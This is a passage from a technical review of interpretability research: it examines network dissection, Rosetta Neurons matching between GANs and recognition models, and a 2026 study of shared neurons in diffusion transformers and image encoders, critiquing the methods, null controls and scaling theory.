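Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match human concepts best, while units important to one class or none have lower IoUs. A natural explanation is that snow or a bed is useful evidence for many kinds of scene, while a unit that serves only one class can respond to any mixture of features that identifies it. The list of labels may also contribute, because the 2020 version has objects, parts, materials and colours but no whole scenes. A unit that responded to the overall look of a ski resort would therefore have no suitable label.

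### Are these units really detectors?

Calling unit 150 an airplane detector may overstate what it does. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that none of the hidden units they examined is an object detector. Their main example is an AlexNet unit for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. At the lower activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something other than a monarch.

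They also examined the units with the highest dissection scores for buses in three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on the same kinds of scene as the one in the 2020 paper. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but buses made up less than three quarters of the 60 images that activated each unit most.

The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images. A unit can carry a lot of information about an object that rare and still be a poor detector of it by itself. Airplanes are about as rare in ImageNet, at two classes in a thousand. If unit 150 makes errors equally often on airplanes and on other objects, nearly 99% of the ImageNet pictures above its threshold show no airplane either, even though its balanced accuracy is 85.6%.

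The objection is more serious for units that respond to a feature that only tends to accompany an object. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. The same could be true of tree units.

### The classifier and the generator side by side

The classifier was trained with labels for 365 kinds of scene, which might have led it to learn distinctions that depend on objects. Bau and colleagues therefore applied the same procedure to a Progressive GAN, which was trained without labels. Its 2.2 million training photographs were all of kitchens, so the data was still sorted by scene, but no labels distinguished one kitchen from another.

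Both dissections use masks that cover the top 1% of a unit's activations. They also use the same segmentation network, which labels the classifier's input photographs and the generator's output images. For each dissected network, the table gives the matches with an IoU above 0.04 in the layer that matches the most kinds of object.

| | Scene classifier (VGG-16) | Kitchen generator (Progressive GAN) |
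|---|---|---|
| Layer | conv5_3, last of 13 convolutional layers | layer 5 of 15 |
| Units in the layer | 512 | 512 |
| Size of each map | 14 by 14 | 16 by 16 |
| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |

The classifier's figures are counts of distinct concepts. The paper describes the generator's figures as numbers of units, but they may also be counts of concepts, because the paper says that ovens and chairs each match many units. The two columns are therefore only roughly comparable.

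The difference in objects is hard to interpret because the classifier was trained on 365 kinds of scene and the generator only on kitchens. An airplane unit wouldn't help generate kitchens. Training both networks on the same photographs would be a fairer test.

The generator's emphasis on parts may not be specific to kitchens, since the living room generator in *GAN Dissection* also had more part units than object units. It might reflect the generator's task. To draw a chair, a network has to put the seat and legs in the right places, while a classifier may only need to detect that a chair is present. This explanation is a guess, and many of the "parts" are only halves of an object's bounding box.

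Bau and colleagues name one concept, the tree, as present in both kinds of network. The generator's tree units come from the model trained on churches, not the one trained on kitchens. The other generators from *GAN Dissection* add to the list. VGG-16 and the living room generator both have units for sofas, and VGG-16 and the conference room generator both have units for people's heads. But each of these matches involves a generator trained on a different kind of scene, and the overlap is in the English words used to label the units.

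In the classifier, the number of object types matched rises towards the last convolutional layer, where it is highest. The number of part types peaks at 25 two layers earlier, in a layer that also matches 28 object types. In the generator, both counts peak in layer 5, about a third of the way from the random input to the image.

The generator's object units peak in layer 5 rather than in its very first layers, even though a generator runs in roughly the opposite direction to a classifier. The size of the maps may explain this. The first layers have 4 by 4 maps, in which each position stands for a block of 64 by 64 pixels, too coarse to outline most objects. The peaks in layer 5 and in the classifier's conv5_3 occur at the same spatial scale. Each position in layer 5 stands for 16 by 16 pixels, as it does in conv5_3, whose 14 by 14 maps cover a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

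This may be partly an effect of the method, since units get higher IoU scores when their maps are fine enough to follow an object. Dissection also can't score VGG-16's fully connected layers, which have no maps, so "the last layer" here means the last layer that dissection can score. The generator's earliest layers or the classifier's final layers could represent objects just as well without dissection detecting it.

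A lampshade unit in the kitchen generator helps cause a lampshade to appear in the picture, whereas a unit in the classifier responds to an existing picture, and its response can be incorrect.

Bau and colleagues used an adversarial attack, a change to the pixels that people can't see but that makes the classifier mislabel the image. After one attack, VGG-16 classified a ski resort as a bedroom. Its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, although all of these were still visible. Its units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units most important to the correct class and to the false one changed the most.

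The ablation results are also not directly comparable, because Bau and colleagues chose the church generator's 20 tree units for their overlap with trees and the classifier's 20 units for their effect on recognizing ski resorts. No experiment tested whether tree units have the same function in both networks.

### The comparison that is missing

Bau and colleagues compared both the classifier and the generator with the segmentation network, but not directly with each other. They scored the classifier's units on real photographs and the generator's units on its own images. They showed that both kinds of network contain units that receive the same human labels, and that ablating small groups of units has specific effects in each.

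Units with the same label can respond to different things, like the crown unit and the trunk unit in the earlier example. If each marked a separate quarter of the tree, each would have an IoU of 0.25 with the tree, six times the cut-off, but their IoU with each other would be zero. The 2017 rotation experiments don't show whether a generator's tree unit and a classifier's tree unit respond to the same thing, because they tested only classifiers and measured agreement with human concepts. To find out, one has to record both units on the same images.

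## Rosetta Neurons: matching units between GANs and five recognition models

*Rosetta Neurons* compared the activation maps of a GAN's units with those of a recognition model's units on the same generated pictures and kept the pairs that agreed best. It didn't use labels or a segmentation network.

### The models

The researchers used three GAN designs and five recognition models.

| Model | Type | Training images |
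|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | ImageNet |
| BigGAN | GAN | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN, two separate generators | LSUN cats; LSUN horses |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional classifier | ImageNet, with labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional encoder, self-distillation | ImageNet, without labels |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer encoder, self-distillation | ImageNet, without labels |
| MAE | Transformer encoder, masked autoencoder | ImageNet, without labels |
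| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional encoder, trained with captions | WebImageText, pictures with text from the web |

Six of the eight designs learned from ImageNet, so a match between, say, BigGAN and ResNet50 might reflect peculiarities of that dataset. StyleGAN-XL is tied even more closely to recognition, because its training used features from networks already trained to recognise images. The StyleGAN2 matches are better evidence that units are shared more generally, because its cat and horse generators learned from LSUN and both have units that match units in all five recognition models.

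### From generated images to matched units

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Feed random inputs to the GAN. Store each image it makes, along with the maps of its units in all layers.
2. Feed the images to a recognition model and store its maps too. In both networks, the researchers use the values after the nonlinearity (ReLU or its smoother relative GELU), because they found that these values tend to give distinct maps.
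3. For each pair of units, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one, filling the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation of the two units over all positions in all images.
5. Keep the pair only if each unit is among the other's K most correlated units. The researchers use K = 5.
6. Repeat this with the other recognition models, and keep the generator units that have a match in every one.
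7. Group the generator units that nearly duplicate each other.

The comparison covers units in different layers, since nothing guarantees that two networks represent a nose at the same depth. Suppose there are n images and the shared grid has m by m positions, so that each unit supplies N = nm² values. For a generator unit g and a recognition unit d, with means ḡ and d̄ and standard deviations s(g) and s(d) over those values, the correlation is

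r(g, d) = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ (g − ḡ)(d − d̄) / (s(g) · s(d))

The sum runs over every position in every image. The match rule is then:

A generator unit g and a recognition model unit d match if d is among the K recognition model units with the highest r(g, ·) and g is among the K generator units with the highest r(·, d).

The formulas printed in *Rosetta Neurons* differ from these in two ways. First, the correlation is not divided by N − 1. This matters because each pair is compared on a grid the size of its larger map, so N varies between pairs. A pair on a 64 by 64 grid would score about 64 times as high as an equally correlated pair on an 8 by 8 grid. Second, the paper treats the correlation as a distance and selects the K units that *minimise* it, which would pick the most negatively correlated units. Both look like slips in the write-up, because the text defines Rosetta Neurons as positively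 correlated. Dravid and colleagues print the correct versions in their 2026 paper.

An invented example with two units in each network shows how the rule works.

| | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| g₂ | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With K = 1, each unit has a single closest match. The rule keeps only one of the four pairs, g₁ and d₁, because they are each other's closest match. The closest match for g₂ is also d₁, but d₁ correlates more strongly with g₁, so the rule discards that pair even though its correlation of 0.70 is the second highest in the table. Likewise, the closest match for d₂ is g₁, but g₁ correlates more strongly with d₁.

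With K = 2, all four would survive, because each network has only two units. In networks with thousands of units, K = 5 is still strict, but a unit can have several partners. This is useful because networks often have several units for the same thing, which the researchers call synonyms.

The sixth step can produce many combinations from one generator unit. If the unit has five partners in each of the five recognition models, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to pick one partner per model. The researchers therefore also match the generator with itself. Two generator units that are among each other's closest matches go into the same group, and each group counts as one concept.

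All the matches run through the generator, and the recognition models' units are never compared with each other. If two of them correlate with the same generator unit at a and b, their correlation with each other can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.9, this is 0.62, so the two recognition units must also resemble each other. When both are 0.7, it is −0.02, so the recognition units could be unrelated, each matching a different part of what the generator unit does. The paper doesn't report how strongly its matched units correlate, so we can't tell which case is typical.

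### How many matches would arise by chance?

Mutual nearest neighbours come from work on finding an object from one picture in another. Dekel, Oron and colleagues (2015) called such pairs "best buddies" in *Best-Buddies Similarity for Robust Template Matching*. Their neighbours are pixels or small patches close in colour and position. These are found by minimising a real distance, which may explain the slip in the later paper.

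*Rosetta Neurons* cites work by Dekel and colleagues to argue that the rule discards noisy matches, because two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. But Dekel and colleagues derived this probability for independent points on a line and evaluated it numerically for normal distributions. A network's units are not independent draws from a distribution, so the result supports the rule only by analogy.

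An illustration in "Rosetta Neurons" also shows that false matches remain. It uses two sets of points, each containing one group from a shared distribution and one from a distribution unique to that set. In one set, 95% of the matched points belonged to the shared group, but only 60% did in the other, where the two groups overlapped. "Rosetta Neurons" also notes that matched pairs aren't necessarily semantically correct.

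A more basic problem is that the rule only ranks correlations and ignores their size. If every number in the table above were a hundred times smaller, the rule would still keep the same pair, with a correlation of 0.008. It keeps the largest correlation in any table, because that correlation is the highest in both its row and its column. The method will therefore find at least one match between any two networks, even if neither has learned anything.

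Mutual nearest-neighbor matching could find far more than one pair by chance. Suppose the correlations between 1,000 generator units and 1,000 recognition units were independent random numbers. Each of the million correlations would have a 1 in 1,999 chance of being the largest in its row and column combined, so about 500 pairs would match by chance, even at K = 1. Real correlations are far from independent, so this isn't an estimate for the GANs, but it shows why a raw count of matches means little without a null control.

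*Rosetta Neurons* reports no controls with untrained networks or shuffled images. Dravid and colleagues added both controls in 2026 for a different set of models.

Requiring a match in all five recognition models gives some protection against chance matches. If a tenth of the generator's units had a chance match in each model, independently of the others, only one unit in 100,000 would have a match in all five. But the five searches use the same images and the same generator maps, so they aren't independent. A generator unit that is active mainly in the middle of the image could match a centre-biased unit in each model.

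One could measure how much position contributes to the correlation by comparing the generator's map for one picture with the recognition model's map for an unrelated picture. Any remaining correlation would come from where the units tend to be active.

The matches also depend on the number of images, which was 1,600 in the 2023 study. When Dravid and colleagues varied the number for a diffusion model and an encoder, the set of matches stabilized only near 50,000 images. That search used different networks and kept only the closest match, so GANs may need fewer images. Still, some of the 2023 matches might change with a new sample of 1,600.

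### About fifty concepts

The method typically yields around 50 concepts for each dataset. The researchers looked at the maps for each concept and named it if they could. For tench, a freshwater fish that is one of ImageNet's categories, the concepts include the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt. Others, such as contours, shading and skin tone, don't correspond to any object.

Fifty concepts is a small number compared with the size of the networks. A transformer of DINO-ViT's size has 36,864 MLP units (12 layers of 3,072). Several units can belong to one concept, and the paper doesn't report how many do, so the share of units they include is unknown. An unmatched unit isn't necessarily unique to its network, because it may match units in four of the recognition models and narrowly miss a match in the fifth.

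For BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, which take a category as input, the researchers present the concepts one category at a time, with separate dictionaries for tench, churches, goldfish, espresso and briards (a breed of dog). A match found on briards shows that two units vary together across pictures of briards. They might behave differently on churches, where one could respond to windows and the other to nothing. A unit that matched the same partner across many categories would be a much better candidate for a shared concept, but the paper doesn't count such cases.

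*Rosetta Neurons* lists the matching units for four concepts shared by a StyleGAN2 generator and all five recognition models. The units for one of these concepts, the colour red, are closer to the pixels than the units for the other three in both the generator and the two transformers. In StyleGAN2, the unit for red is in layer 9, while the others are in layers 5 and 6, further from the finished image. In the transformers, the units for red are in layers 0 and 1, right after the pixels, and the others are in layers 6 to 11. One would expect this if a generator and a recognition model process an image in roughly opposite orders, but four hand-picked concepts can only illustrate the pattern.

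A match for red is also less surprising than a match for a nose. A generator's late layers must set each region's colour, and a recognition model's early layers receive those colours almost directly. Even an untrained convolutional network computes random weighted sums of red, green and blue, and some of these would rise with redness. A recognition model might therefore need little or no learning to match a trained generator's red unit. Running the search with a trained GAN and an untrained recognition model would show which of the 50 concepts still have matches. Contours and shading seem more likely than heads and hands to match without training.

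The researchers can also generate pictures to see what a unit responds to. They take the recognition unit's map for an image, then search for random inputs that make the generator's matching unit produce the same map. Different starting points lead to different pictures, and what the pictures have in common is a clue to the concept. The red unit was active on a hat in the example image, but the generated pictures had red in the same place and no hat, which suggests that the unit responds to the color.

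### A tongue unit without a tongue

One of the concepts for briards appears to be a tongue. In one of the three example pictures, the dog has no visible tongue, but the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 are both active where a tongue would normally be.

The researchers present this as a possible spurious correlation. They suggest that the units may respond to what usually surrounds a tongue, such as the lower part of a dog's face. In images of only briards, the tongue, chin and area under the nose are almost always in the same arrangement, so the correlation can't show which of them the units respond to.

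The example casts doubt on the label "tongue" more than on the match. If the two units responded to unrelated things that coincide in most pictures, we would expect their responses to differ on an unusual picture. Instead, the same apparent error appeared in both, which suggests that they respond to the same thing and that it isn't quite a tongue. However, this is only one picture, and the five recognition models didn't all respond in the same way.

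The same activity may also have different explanations in the two networks. If the unit detects tongues in DINO-ResNet50, the activity is a false detection. In StyleGAN-XL, it could be a tongue unit whose effect later layers suppressed, as happened when Bau and colleagues forced door units on in the sky and no door appeared. Ablating the unit in pictures that do have a tongue would help show whether it is a tongue unit.

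### Reconstructing a photograph

GAN inversion means finding the random input z that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. The usual approach is to start with some z, measure how far the generated image is from the photograph, and adjust z by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The matched units offer another way to measure that difference. The researchers feed the photograph I to a recognition model and store the maps of its matched units. They then adjust z until the generator's partner units have similar maps. For one pair of units, the similarity is

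a(g, d) = (1/m²) · Σ [(g(z) − ḡ)/s(g)] · [(d(I) − d̄)/s(d)]

Here the sum runs over the positions of a single image, while the means and standard deviations come from the earlier search over many images. (As with the correlation, the printed version omits the division by the number of positions.) Averaging a(g, d) over all matched pairs gives L_act, and the search looks for the z that minimises

−L_act + α · L_reg

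L_reg is a penalty on large values of z, and α sets its weight.

As written, a(g, d) isn't a true correlation, because it uses averages from the whole collection instead of the current image. It can exceed 1 when both units are unusually active. Wherever the recognition unit is above its average, a(g, d) also keeps rising as the generator's unit becomes more active. The search therefore pushes the generator towards strong activity there, and relies on the penalty and the generator itself to keep the image realistic.

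If both maps have an active region but in different places, the search moves the feature. For example, a nose on the left of the generated picture shifts to where the photograph has one. If the unit is active in only one of the two maps, the feature appears or disappears.

Because this search never compares pixels, the photograph can show something the generator can't produce. Given pictures of dogs, the generator trained on cats produced cats in matching poses, using units for noses, ears and contours. It also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with a similar layout. These results require the matched units to respond similarly to dogs and cats, and to drawings and photographs. The units were matched using only generated cats, so this is a modest test on new images, which chance correlations would probably have failed. But the researchers show selected pictures and don't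 measure how often the poses agree.

The researchers measured how much the matches help to reconstruct ordinary photographs. They took 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, five per category, and inverted them with StyleGAN-XL. The baseline used only a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a recognition network computes from the photograph and its reconstruction. The other versions added L_act to this loss.

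| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP-ResNet50 matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all five models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR measures pixel errors on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 13.99 to 15.42 means the mean squared error fell by about 28%. The typical error would fall from about 20% of the full brightness range to about 17%, so even the better reconstructions are quite far from the originals. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a perceptual distance.

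The matches improved all three measures. Matching across all five models gave the highest PSNR and SSIM, but its LPIPS of 0.46 was worse than the 0.44 for CLIP alone. This might be because requiring a match in every model leaves fewer generator units to guide the search, or because the five sets of recognition units pull the search in slightly different directions.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the matches acting directly on the generator's early layers and constraining the layout, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a poor solution. This is consistent with LPIPS improving even though the baseline already optimised a perceptual loss.

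These results show that the matches carry usable information about a photograph, but not that mutual nearest neighbours work better than other pairs. The baseline has no term for pixel errors, so almost any extra information about where things are in the image might raise PSNR. A fairer comparison would replace the matches with an equal number of other pairs, such as pairs that correlate well but aren't mutual nearest neighbours, or add a simple pixel loss to the baseline.

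### Editing pictures through the random input

To edit a generated picture, the researchers alter the maps of the matched units in the generator by hand, then use the same method to search for a z that produces the altered maps. To zoom in, they double the size of each map and keep the central part. To move an object, they shift the maps and fill the gap with zeros. To duplicate an object, they shift one copy of the maps left and another right, then join the left half of the first to the right half of the second.

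An edit can also change only one or two units. Setting a unit's whole map to its lowest value and searching again emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain, and removed trees, a lava eruption and the food on a plate. Raising a unit's values added foam to an espresso and a tongue to a dog. Each edit takes 500 steps of gradient descent and less than five minutes on one GPU.

Bau and colleagues had edited images by changing the units directly. *Rosetta Neurons* also tried this, but found that it caused artifacts in large GANs that generate many kinds of image. It changed z instead, so that the generator would produce the new activations in its normal way.

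The pictures look better as a result, but they are weaker evidence that the units cause anything. In an ablation, the researcher changes the chosen units and leaves the earlier layers alone, so any change in the picture must come from those units. A new z can change every unit in the generator. Suppose a unit is active whenever the generator draws beer but has no influence on the picture. Searching for a z that turns the unit off will still tend to find a picture without beer, because z determines both the unit's activation and the picture.

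The edits test whether the correlation holds when someone deliberately changes a unit's activation. Gradient descent could have lowered the beer unit's activation while leaving the beer in the glass, but it didn't in the examples shown. However, the researchers chose the units by hand, and they report neither a success rate nor a measurement comparable to the lost tree area in the church generator.

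They also didn't ablate any units in the recognition models, and the earlier ablations of classifiers involved other units in other networks.

### Two GANs, and diffusion models

The method can't directly match two GANs. Recognition models all accept the same image, but a GAN's input is a list of random numbers, and the same list produces unrelated pictures in two different GANs. Comparing the maps position by position would require finding two inputs that give the same image, and the reconstructions above show that this search is imprecise. The alternative is to go through a recognition model that both GANs match, but two units can each correlate at 0.7 with a third and be uncorrelated with each other. Comparing recognition models through a generator has the same weakness.

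The researchers also tried diffusion models, including those that denoise a compressed version of the image, without success. They suspect the repeated denoising steps are the reason. Late in the process, the input already contains most of the content, so it may determine the result more than any particular unit does. If so, the units mostly enhance or edit an existing picture, and a unit responsible for trees, for example, is less likely to form.

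They didn't test this guess, and it isn't obvious that an editing role would prevent a match. To sharpen a blurry tree, a network has to respond to the tree, and a unit that did so could still correlate with a classifier's tree unit. Dravid and colleagues later did find matches in diffusion models that generate an image in one step, where no half-finished picture is available as input. That fits the explanation, but they also used newer transformer-based models and about 30 times as many images, and either change might explain the matches.

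## Matching neurons between diffusion transformers and image encoders as both grow

*Rosetta Neurons* found about fifty concepts per dataset that a GAN shared with five recognition models, but its search failed on diffusion models. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues found matches for neurons in diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. They also examined how the number of shared neurons changes as both networks grow.

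Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matching neurons grows with the size of the networks, but less than proportionally, so ten times as many neurons bring fewer than ten times as many matches. The number might have stopped growing if the visual world contained only a limited number of things worth representing with their own neuron.

### Diffusion in a single step

In an ordinary diffusion model, each neuron produces a different activation map at each denoising step, and it isn't obvious which one to compare with an encoder's map. A one-step model runs only once, so each neuron has a single map for each picture, and the model's input contains no partly denoised image.

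The smaller generators use a method called pixel MeanFlow, or pMF, from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026). Training mixes an image x with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

As t increases from 0 to 1, z moves from the image x to pure noise ε at velocity ε − x. The paths of many image-noise pairs pass through the same z, so a network that receives only z can at best learn the average of their velocities. Flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models, start from noise and follow these average velocities backwards. The resulting path bends, so they take many small steps and compute a new velocity at each.

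pMF learns the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path instead. If u is the average over the full path from noise to image, one subtraction gives the picture:

picture = noise − u

In practice the network outputs the picture directly, and the training procedure converts it into a velocity to compute the error. Velocities contain noise, which a network of limited size has trouble reproducing pixel by pixel, and versions of pMF that output velocities did far worse. The working version reaches a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.22 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, so its pictures are close to photographs by that measure. (Its training also includes a loss computed with a recognition network, which could itself encourage shared neurons.)

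The encoders come from three families: OpenCLIP, trained to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, trained by self-distillation; and Pixio, trained to predict pixels. Dravid and colleagues paired networks of similar size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each row of the table lists the encoders they matched with one generator. The number after a slash is the patch width.

| Generator | DINOv2 | Pixio | OpenCLIP |
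|---|---|---|---|
| pMF DiT-B/16 | ViT-B/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| pMF DiT-L/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/14 |
| pMF DiT-H/16 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-H/16 | ViT-H/14 |
| Sana DiT-1.6B | none | ViT-1B/16 | ViT-bigG/14 |
| Flux.2 klein DiT-4B | none | ViT-5B/16 | EVA-02-CLIP-E/14 |

Thirteen runs match a generator with one encoder, and eight more match a generator with two encoders at once.

The generators get bigger down the table, but they also differ in other ways. The three pMF models share a design and were trained on ImageNet. Sana and Flux.2 come from other developers, and Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, describes a network that generates images from text. A difference between the third and fifth rows could therefore come from the training data or the task as well as from size.

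The largest generator may not be a true one-step model either. Black Forest Labs' page for it, *flux-2-klein-4b*, describes a model distilled to four steps. If Dravid and colleagues ran all four, the later steps took a partly finished image as input. If they ran only one, they used the model in a way its developers had not tuned it for.

### The search

For each combination, the generator makes 50,000 pictures and the encoder processes them. The search covers only MLP neurons and ignores tokens that represent the whole picture. The correlation works the same way as for the GANs. On a 16 by 16 grid, it uses 12.8 million values per neuron.

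The GAN study accepted pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Here each neuron has to be the other's single closest match, so no neuron can appear in two pairs. This makes the counts easier to interpret, since a few near-duplicate neurons for one concept can't produce many pairs. But the rule still sets no minimum correlation.

### More matches, but a smaller share

The number of matched neurons, R, follows a power law in the number of neurons, N:

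R = cN^α

Here c is a constant, and the fitted exponents α are about 0.5 to 0.7. The number of matches would grow in proportion to network size if α were 1 and stay constant if α were 0.

With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so the matched share falls by about 60%. For example, if a network with 40,000 neurons had 4,000 matches, one with 400,000 would have about 16,000, and the share would fall from 10% to 4%. The share would fall by 68% with an exponent of 0.5 and by 50% with an exponent of 0.7.

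Parameters grow faster than neurons, because a wider layer has more connections per neuron. A standard ViT-B has 36,864 MLP neurons and a ViT-H has 163,840, which is 4.4 times as many neurons for roughly seven times the parameters. If the number of matches scales with the neuron count to the power of 0.6, the ViT-H would have about 2.4 times as many matches.

The evidence that growth is slower than proportional is stronger than the evidence for the exact exponents. The fits use five sizes each of Pixio and OpenCLIP and only three of DINOv2, and other flattening curves might fit nearly as well over so short a range. But the matched share shrinks as the models grow for all three encoder families, which were trained in different ways. The DINOv2 runs use only pMF generators, so a change of generator can't explain the decline there. When Dravid and colleagues accepted more than one closest match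 per neuron in the OpenCLIP runs, they found more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1.

The count includes neurons for faces and neurons for the colour red alike. In OpenCLIP, the matched neurons occur at many depths, with no consistent pattern across model sizes. In ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million parameters, they are most common in the early layers, where one would expect neurons for colours and edges more than for whole objects.

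Dravid and colleagues found similar growth in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and the matched neurons in larger models responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One of these neurons picked out JavaScript from a mixture of six programming languages almost perfectly. Earlier, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reported that 1–5% of neurons were universal across five GPT-2 models with different random starting points.

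### How many matches chance produces

Bigger networks have more candidates for matching, so the number of matches might rise with size even if the networks had learned nothing. To test this, Dravid and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks of different sizes. They conclude that neither the architecture nor the larger number of candidates explains the trend.

In a second null control, they kept the trained networks but shuffled the positions of one network's activations before computing the correlations. A neuron's value for the corner of a dog picture might then be paired with the value of a neuron in the other network for the middle of a church. Each neuron keeps the same set of values, so one that is rarely active stays rarely active. Over three shuffles at each size, the search found only about 20 to 100 matches, with no steady increase as the networks grew.

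This is far below the rate of about one neuron in two that independent random correlations would give. The likely reason is that thousands of neurons have their highest chance correlation with the same few neurons, those with rare, extreme activations, and each of those few can have only one partner.

The shuffle also breaks up pairs that match only because of position, such as two neurons that are both active along the bottom of every picture. These pairs would therefore look genuine in the real search. Comparing whole maps from unrelated pictures would reveal them.

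In a test with pMF DiT-B/16 and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, one of the smallest pairs, the matches stabilized only at about 50,000 images. Larger networks have more candidate neurons for each match and may need more images. Any error that grows with network size would also change the exponent.

Another concern is that the encoders might respond oddly to generated pictures. The researchers therefore matched two encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, once on real photographs and once on generated pictures. With 25,000 to 50,000 pictures, there were about 93 matches on generated pictures for every 100 on photographs, and about 86 of them were the same in both sets (an intersection over union of roughly 0.8).

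Generated pictures are a reasonable substitute for photographs when the networks are encoders. The test can't include the generator's own neurons, because their activations are available only while it makes a picture.

### Dividing neurons among features

To explain why matches grow slowly, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as a system that divides limited capacity among features. They rank the features by importance and assume that importance falls as a power of rank r:

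w_r = Cr^(−β), with β > 1

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. They also assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it must rely on superposition. Other work also links superposition to scaling. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore attribute the steady improvement of larger language models to superposition.

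Each feature has an *isolation score*, s_r, which measures how cleanly a single neuron expresses it. For the neuron that expresses feature r best,

s_r = (variance due to feature r) / (variance due to other features + a fixed amount of noise)

If dog snouts account for six parts of a neuron's variance, other features for one part and noise for one part, the score for snouts is 6/(1 + 1) = 3.

A higher score means the feature is easier to read from that neuron. If everything follows a normal distribution, the neuron's value leaves 1/(1 + s_r) of the feature's variance unexplained. Raising the score from 0 to 1 cuts the unexplained share from 100% to 50%, while raising it from 3 to 4 only cuts it from 25% to 20%. The information gained is ½ log(1 + s_r), which also grows more slowly as the score rises.

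Isolation also has a cost. Normalisation keeps the total variance of N neurons roughly proportional to N, and because of the fixed noise, a neuron needs some of that variance for every bit of isolation. The scores can therefore add up to at most κN, for some constant κ. The best allocation solves this problem:

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN and s_r ≥ 0

At the optimum, shifting a little isolation from one feature to another brings no gain. The marginal value w_r/(1 + s_r) must therefore equal the same number, λ, for every feature that has any isolation, which gives s_r = w_r/λ − 1. This falls with rank and reaches zero at some rank r₀, where λ = Cr₀^(−β). Substituting for λ gives

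s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

The budget determines r₀. Treating rank as continuous and adding up the scores,

κN = ∫ [(r₀/r)^β − 1] dr, from 1 to r₀, = (r₀^β − βr₀)/(β − 1) + 1

In a large network the term r₀^β dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

When β = 2, the right-hand side becomes (r₀ − 1)², so r₀ is 101 if κN is 10,000 and 1,001 if κN is a million. A network with a hundred times as many neurons isolates only about ten times as many features, because much of the extra capacity goes to making the important ones cleaner.

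A feature counts as detectable in another network if its score is at least some threshold τ, which must be greater than 1. Such a feature contributes more variance to its neuron than everything else combined, so two detectable features can't share a neuron. Setting s_r equal to τ gives the rank of the last detectable feature:

r_τ = r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β)

With β = 2 and τ = 3, this is half of r₀, or about 50 features in the smaller network and 500 in the larger one. The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

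To connect isolation with matching, suppose that two networks each have a neuron for snouts, with scores s and s′, and that everything else in the two neurons is unrelated. Their correlation is then

1/√((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

The correlation is 0.75 if both scores are 3. It falls to 0.2 if both are 0.25, and another neuron could then easily be a closer match.

The solution also predicts what Dravid and colleagues call the *Neuron Polarization Effect*. Shared neurons should become more monosemantic as networks grow, while the others become more crowded and polysemantic. In the β = 2 example, the feature at rank 10 has a score of about 100 in the smaller network and 10,000 in the larger one. The number of features grows at least as fast as N, much faster than r₀, so a growing share of features has no isolation.

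### What the derivation assumes

The derivation explains a curve that Dravid and colleagues had already measured, and nobody has measured β separately. Some β greater than 1 can produce any exponent between 0 and 1. If β were below 1, the same equations would make r₀ grow in proportion to N, so the slow growth follows from the assumption about how quickly importance falls. An independent estimate of β for images would make the power law a test of the theory.

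The researchers tested the matching procedure on simulated pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons each. They gave the networks the isolation scores that the theory predicts and mixed the background features independently in each network. The search recovered counts that grew with exponents close to 1/β. This is evidence that the search can detect such a structure, but because the simulated networks were built to have it, the test doesn't show that real networks do.

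The assumption that a network benefits from isolating features in single neurons is more doubtful. Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene classifier on a randomly rotated layer, and it did almost as well as the one with the original neurons. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet derived the effect from how training works.

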